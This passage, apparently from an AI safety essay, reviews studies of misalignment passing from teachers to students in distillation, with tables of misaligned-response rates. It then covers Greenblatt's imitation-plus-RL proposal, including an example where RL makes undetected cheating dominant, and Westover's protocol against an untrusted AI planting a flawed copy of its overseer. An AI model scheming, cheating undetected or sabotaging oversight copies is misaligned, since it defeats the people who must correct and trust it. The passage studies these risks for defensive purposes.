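The second of these has experimental support. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, showed that this also happens in on-policy distillation, where the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. They fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses on one kind of task, such as medical advice. They then trained students that started from the same original model on harmless prompts. The table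 gives the average share of misaligned responses on later tests for students based on Llama-3.1-8B. The share was 6.7 percent for the original model and 83.3 percent for the teachers.

| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

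On general prompts, supervision from the teacher's probabilities passed on more misalignment than the teacher's written answers did. In a separate test with Qwen3-14B, removing misaligned student answers before each update didn't reduce the transfer. So a developer can't make token scores safe just by filtering the text being scored. These results are consistent with rare errors spreading slowly under reverse KL if, as Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest, a general trait affects many decisions the student already makes often.

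The transfer also worked in the other direction, with aligned teachers bringing misaligned students back close to their original behaviour, even when the prompts were not specifically about safety. This supports the hope that students can copy good conduct from a teacher, but these students had been aligned before and may have been unusually easy to restore.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to the student learning a steering vector, a shift in a model's internal activity that produces the trait. The effect occurs mainly when both models began with the same weights. Greenblatt's cheapest student, the strong model's base model, is therefore especially likely to pick up hidden traits.

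The risk remains even when the student is unrelated to the teacher. Prasanna and colleagues transferred mathematical skill from a Qwen3 model to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. As a stand-in for misalignment, they prompted the teacher to express love for a particular animal, then removed every training example that mentioned animals. The trained student still named the teacher's animal as its favourite 34 percent of the time.

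The best remedy was to train on 1,000 examples sixteen times instead of 16,000 once. This reduced the preference to 2 percent and preserved the gain in mathematics. Rewording the teacher's answers reduced the preference to 5 percent, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 77 to 53 percent. Another method worked only when an instruction during training named the specific animal, so a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't use it.

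An animal preference is much simpler than scheming, so a remedy for one may not work for the other. Repeating a small set of written answers has no direct equivalent in on-policy distillation, because the student keeps writing new text. Even a failed transfer of skills could be informative. Prasanna and colleagues argue that a weaker student that inherits a bad trait may also be worse at hiding it, so testing the student could expose a problem in the teacher.

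### Imitating first and adding reinforcement learning

If the student does learn to act like a schemer, Greenblatt suggests then training it to imitate people or a weaker model that doesn't scheme, and using reinforcement learning to bring its skill back. This last step might take little training because the student already has the ability and has only stopped using it.

Only the imitation stage is limited by the teacher's ability. The reward stage can take the student further, but it may also change the conduct the student learned from the trusted model. Greenblatt warns that rewarding more capable behaviour may bring back the scheming model that the student already knows how to imitate. As a possible safeguard, the developer could label the strong model's examples as coming from a potentially misaligned AI and the trusted model's examples as coming from an aligned one. Reinforcement learning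 would then use only the aligned label, in the hope that the student keeps the conduct associated with it.

Penalizing moves away from the trusted model during reinforcement learning helps less than one might expect. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to honest solutions and to cheating it can't detect, and 0 to failures. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy makes each rewarded answer, including undetected cheating, about 22,000 times more likely relative to any failure than under the trusted model.

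| | Easier problem, before → after | Harder problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 20% → 99.5% | 0.01% → 8.7% |
| Undetected cheating | 0.1% → 0.5% | 0.1% → 87.3% |
| Failure | 79.9% → 0.02% | 99.89% → 4.0% |

Before training, the trusted model cheats once in a thousand attempts on both problems. After training, it still rarely cheats on the easier problem, where honest solutions were already common, but it usually cheats on the harder one. A model's good record on problems it can solve is therefore poor evidence of which behavior the reward will reinforce on problems it can't.

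### Letting an untrusted model build the copy

A developer might also ask a powerful, untrusted AI to produce a fast copy of a trusted but slow overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants. The AI could return a copy that works almost everywhere but fails disastrously on one input. Alek Westover studies this as a mathematical game in *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*. In the game, $g$ is the overseer's behaviour, $f$ is the copy, and $x^*$ is the dangerous input, which is drawn at random and which the person doesn't know.

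1. The person has a limited time to test $f$. They can inspect it, ask for the overseer's output on chosen inputs, and question the AI.
2. The developer then puts $f$ to use, and the person can no longer consult the overseer. For each new input, they may exchange a few messages with the AI before deciding whether to flag it.
3. The person wins if they flag $x^*$ whenever $f$ is wrong there. If the AI was honest and $f$ is an exact copy, they must also flag very few inputs.

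Westover proves that the person has a winning strategy if $g$ belongs to a known family of functions that have short descriptions and are quick to compute. The person collects the overseer's outputs on random inputs and considers every function in the family that matches all of them. If the family has $2^{1000}$ members, 70,000 random inputs will almost certainly rule out every function that differs from $g$ on more than 1 percent of inputs.

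Too many functions may survive for the person to list, but the AI can count them and convince the person of the count through an interactive proof, a series of random challenges that a false claim is very likely to fail. For each new input, the AI must also prove that most of the surviving functions give the same output as $f$. If $f$ is an exact copy, this is true for nearly all inputs. In the example, more than a third of the survivors could differ from $g$ on at most 3 percent of inputs. If $f$ is wrong at $x^*$, most survivors will probably give a different output there, and the AI won't be able to prove otherwise.

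Westover lists several obstacles to using this in practice. The theorem assumes that the flaw's location is random, but a malicious AI would choose it. It also assumes a single bad input, though Westover thinks the result may be easy to extend to several. Counting the surviving functions takes unlimited computing power, and the developer needs the untrusted AI's help for as long as the copy is in use.

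Westover's hope that $g$ has a short description resembles the argument that behaving well takes less ability than doing the work itself. A full account of what people value may be very complicated, but a minimum standard of acceptable behaviour could be fairly simple. Even if it is, the theorem protects only against a copy that differs from its overseer. If the overseer would approve a catastrophic action, an exact copy will approve it too, and the procedure gives the person no reason to flag it.
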